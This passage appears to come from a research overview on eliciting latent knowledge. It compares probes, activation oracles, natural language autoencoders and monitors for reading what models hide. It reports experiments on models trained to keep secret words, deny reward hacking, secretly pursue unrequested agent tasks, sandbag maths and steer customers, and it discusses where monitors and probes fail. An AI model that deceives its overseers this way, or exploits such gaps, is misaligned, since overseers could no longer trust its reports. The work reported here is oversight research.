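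On the stories, the best method was to look for cases where the measurements disagreed. Disagreement often means that somebody tampered with some sensors but not others, so a probe can learn from these cases what tampering looks like. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the truth. On a dataset of incorrect programs that passed their tests, no method improved much on the baselines.

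These results show that a translator can be hard to find even if it needs little compute to run. In the profit stories, a reporter existed that would fit easily within ARC's compute limit, but the available training signals did not select it.

### Reporters that answer in words

A linear probe works only for the question it was trained on, whereas ARC wants a reporter that people can question in ordinary language. Later work has often tested such reporters with a game from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues' *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and recovered the word both by prompting the model and by examining its internal state.

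In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations, the numbers in a model's internal state. They used about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and exercises in predicting the words around an activation. For Qwen3-8B, they trained an add-on with about 175 million weights, or 2% of the model's size, in 10 GPU-hours. For Llama 3.3 70B, training took 90 GPU-hours, which is roughly a thousandth of one per cent of the 7 million or so GPU-hours Meta reported using to train the model itself.

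Running an activation oracle takes far more computation than running a probe, because each answer requires running a copy of the whole model. Using the oracle to answer one question about every plan a vault's AI considers could roughly double the computation needed to run the AI. The oracle easily meets ARC's condition on training time but may therefore fail the condition on running time.

The oracles found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. They also did better at recovering hidden instructions that a model had decoded from its prompt (59% against 52%). They matched or beat the best prompting methods on two of three secret-keeping tests. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly without indicating uncertainty.

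An oracle might also reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion, and it is similar to what the human simulator does. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about details such as favourite food. The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. These scores are low, but the oracles could not have found the answers in the text, which gave only the name.

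The natural language autoencoder, a method that takes more compute, trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the second copy as the original model with its later layers removed. Training requires two large networks, but producing a description afterward requires only the first copy.

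*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three models with different secret words. The autoencoder's descriptions gave three different answers, which a reporter could not have produced from the text alone. The autoencoder had been trained only on the original model. Training a new one for each secret-keeping version would have taken more compute than the audit itself. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered most secret words by describing the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's.

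These descriptions can also contain information that the model does not report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B tried to identify hidden attributes such as an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it did better when given descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the text itself.

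However, the training rewards any information that helps rebuild the activation, including information hidden in the choice of words. ARC raised this objection to the contest entry in which a predictor had to rely on its reporter's output. The training also starts from Claude's summaries of the preceding text, which might teach the describing copy to report what an outside reader would notice.

Further training can make a reporter less informative. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of models that kept secret words. In one setting, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on models with the same secret. A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracles in this last group, so they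 had access to it but had learned not to report it.

### Labels that an outside reviewer could not write

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to prevent this kind of imitation by requiring that training labels draw on information an outside reviewer lacks. If someone who saw only a model's answer could write the labels, the reporter might learn to imitate that person.

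Dietz and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two sets of instructions for each task, one neutral and one that encouraged misbehaviour. For example, the biased instructions for reviewing an essay might tell the model to avoid upsetting its author. Claude then labelled the answers knowing which instructions had produced them, much as ARC's trusted operator labels a theft that the observers missed. The reporter is a small add-on that developers switch on after the model has answered. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers had about 3,200 examples from the ordinary model and 2,000 from the altered version that they later tested.

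That altered version exploits flaws that researchers invented in its reward, for example by mentioning the populations of countries when they are irrelevant, and denies doing so. Someone reading the answers has no reason to recognise these flaws.

| Who reviews the answer | Bad answers detected | Good answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model without the add-on | 0% | 100% | 50% |
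| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Altered model with the add-on, conversation recomputed | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Altered model with the add-on, stored computation reused | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The last two rows compare add-ons trained on the ordinary model's answers. Reusing the stored computation lets a review use much less compute because the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again, but it lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points here and by about 9 with training data from the altered model. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

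The add-on could still have learned to rely on clues in the instructions. To check, Dietz and colleagues paired answers with the wrong instructions. A version of Gemma 3 12B trained and tested on its own answers lost 9.2 points of accuracy. A version trained and tested on answers from Qwen3-14B lost 4.5 points, although Gemma could have no memory of why Qwen gave those answers. Dietz and colleagues attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. By this rough estimate, about half the drop came from clues that an imitator could also use.

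The extra computation improved accuracy. On Qwen3-14B, the add-on scored 93.9% and a linear probe scored 88.2%. On topics absent from training, the add-on scored 90.6% and the probe scored 81.0%.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* needs less computation because it adds only a description of the evaluator to the prompt. Developers train the model under several descriptions of flawed evaluators, then use it with a description of a better one. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether one-digit sums were correct, with a training reward that favored agreeing with the user. The method reduced the model's acceptance of wrong sums from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, although three of nine training runs failed. In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on politically biased articles, and the method raised its rate of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%. The rate was 82.0% before training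 on the biased articles.

ARC warned that a reporter might not extrapolate to an unfamiliar description of an overseer. In six of the nine runs on sums, the model did extrapolate, but the task was very easy. Anyone can check a one-digit sum, so these experiments cannot distinguish a model that reports hidden knowledge from one that imitates a careful person.

### Cheap probes against expensive monitors

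In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues compared probes with monitors that take orders of magnitude more compute to run. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which ended with a statement that the model should have known was false. In almost all of these, the transcript itself showed that the statement was false. They then tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly working on tasks their users had not requested, treating another model's judgement as the correct answer.

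The strongest probes scored an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at low false-alarm rates. At a rate of 1%, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large model.

These tests do not require hidden knowledge, since a monitor can infer much of what an agent is doing from its actions. A stricter test used two models that each denied having a particular hidden goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth, but their transcripts had the same structure. A probe distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 0.995, whereas a reporter that imitates a reader of the transcripts could not tell them apart.

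Asking the models directly could work about as well as using the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight models with hidden goals whether they had answered truthfully, and compared the probability that each would admit lying with the probability that it would deny it. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. For many planted secrets, a reporter can be simpler than a probe because the information is already close to the model's output.

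The probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose and deny it. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of this behaviour, so without the example the model may not have believed that it had the goal of doing badly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) raises this problem for many such experiments. If a model doesn't hold the belief researchers tried to give it, its denial isn't a lie, and the test marks a reporter wrong for accurately reporting what the model believes.

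A model's apparent beliefs can also depend on the role it plays. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with other users. Their probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but 2% of its denials to free users. A reporter that reads the model accurately in one role can therefore miss a goal that appears only in another.

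The probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family and generally improved as the models grew, which is evidence against translation already getting harder with size. A linear probe also becomes smaller relative to the whole model, because it grows only with the width of the layer it reads. But ARC's argument concerns predictors that may be far larger than these models.

### How simple the mapping may be

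If single neurons stand for familiar concepts, a translator might need little more than a list of which neurons to read. Many researchers had concluded that networks are more complicated than this, because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If so, researchers would have to train another model to separate the concepts before they could translate them.

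In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread much of this evidence. He estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations count separately. Ordinary improvements to the image model's design, with no change in its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99% to 100%.

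*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a model's neurons and what they contribute to its output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

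This supports the hope for simple translators, although a neuron can be readable without being an accurate reporter. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in language models are sparse and that short descriptions can predict much of what they do. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied that the sparsity results came from one model, and tested 23. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. The share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5%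 in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

If the size of a translator followed the same pattern, the translator could stay within a compute limit and still become larger than the human simulator. However, the number of neurons a model needs for all its predictions is a poor measure of how many a translator needs to answer one question about a diamond.

The choice of text also affects the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers want interpretability partly to find problems in situations they did not anticipate. A neuron that has one clear function on ordinary text may behave differently in those situations, which are where people most need an honest reporter.

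### Questions that nobody can mark

Researchers need to know the right answers to score a reporter, so they test it on things they understand, such as sums, secret words and planted goals. Mallen and colleagues note that this makes experiments on questions that human experts can't answer impractical. The tests therefore leave out the cases that concern ARC most, in which a predictor relies on variables that match no human concept.

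Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so their training strongly favors representing human concepts. Training on video, physical measurements or a predictor's own experiments might favor this less. Success with language models is therefore good evidence that readouts that take little compute can work on similar systems, but weaker evidence that they can work on predictors trained on other kinds of data. No number of successes would show that a readout method meets the worst-case standard.

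The experiments also provide little evidence about which reporter a penalty on computation would select. A more direct test would train the same kind of reporter under several such penalties, using labels from people who were fooled by some of the examples, and then check its answers on new deceptions. In a harder version, researchers could train a predictor on individual cells in the Game of Life, label the examples using only coarse cell counts, and use the full grid to check whether the reporter detected a change that the counts did not show. They would still have to decide in advance which patterns of cells to ask about.
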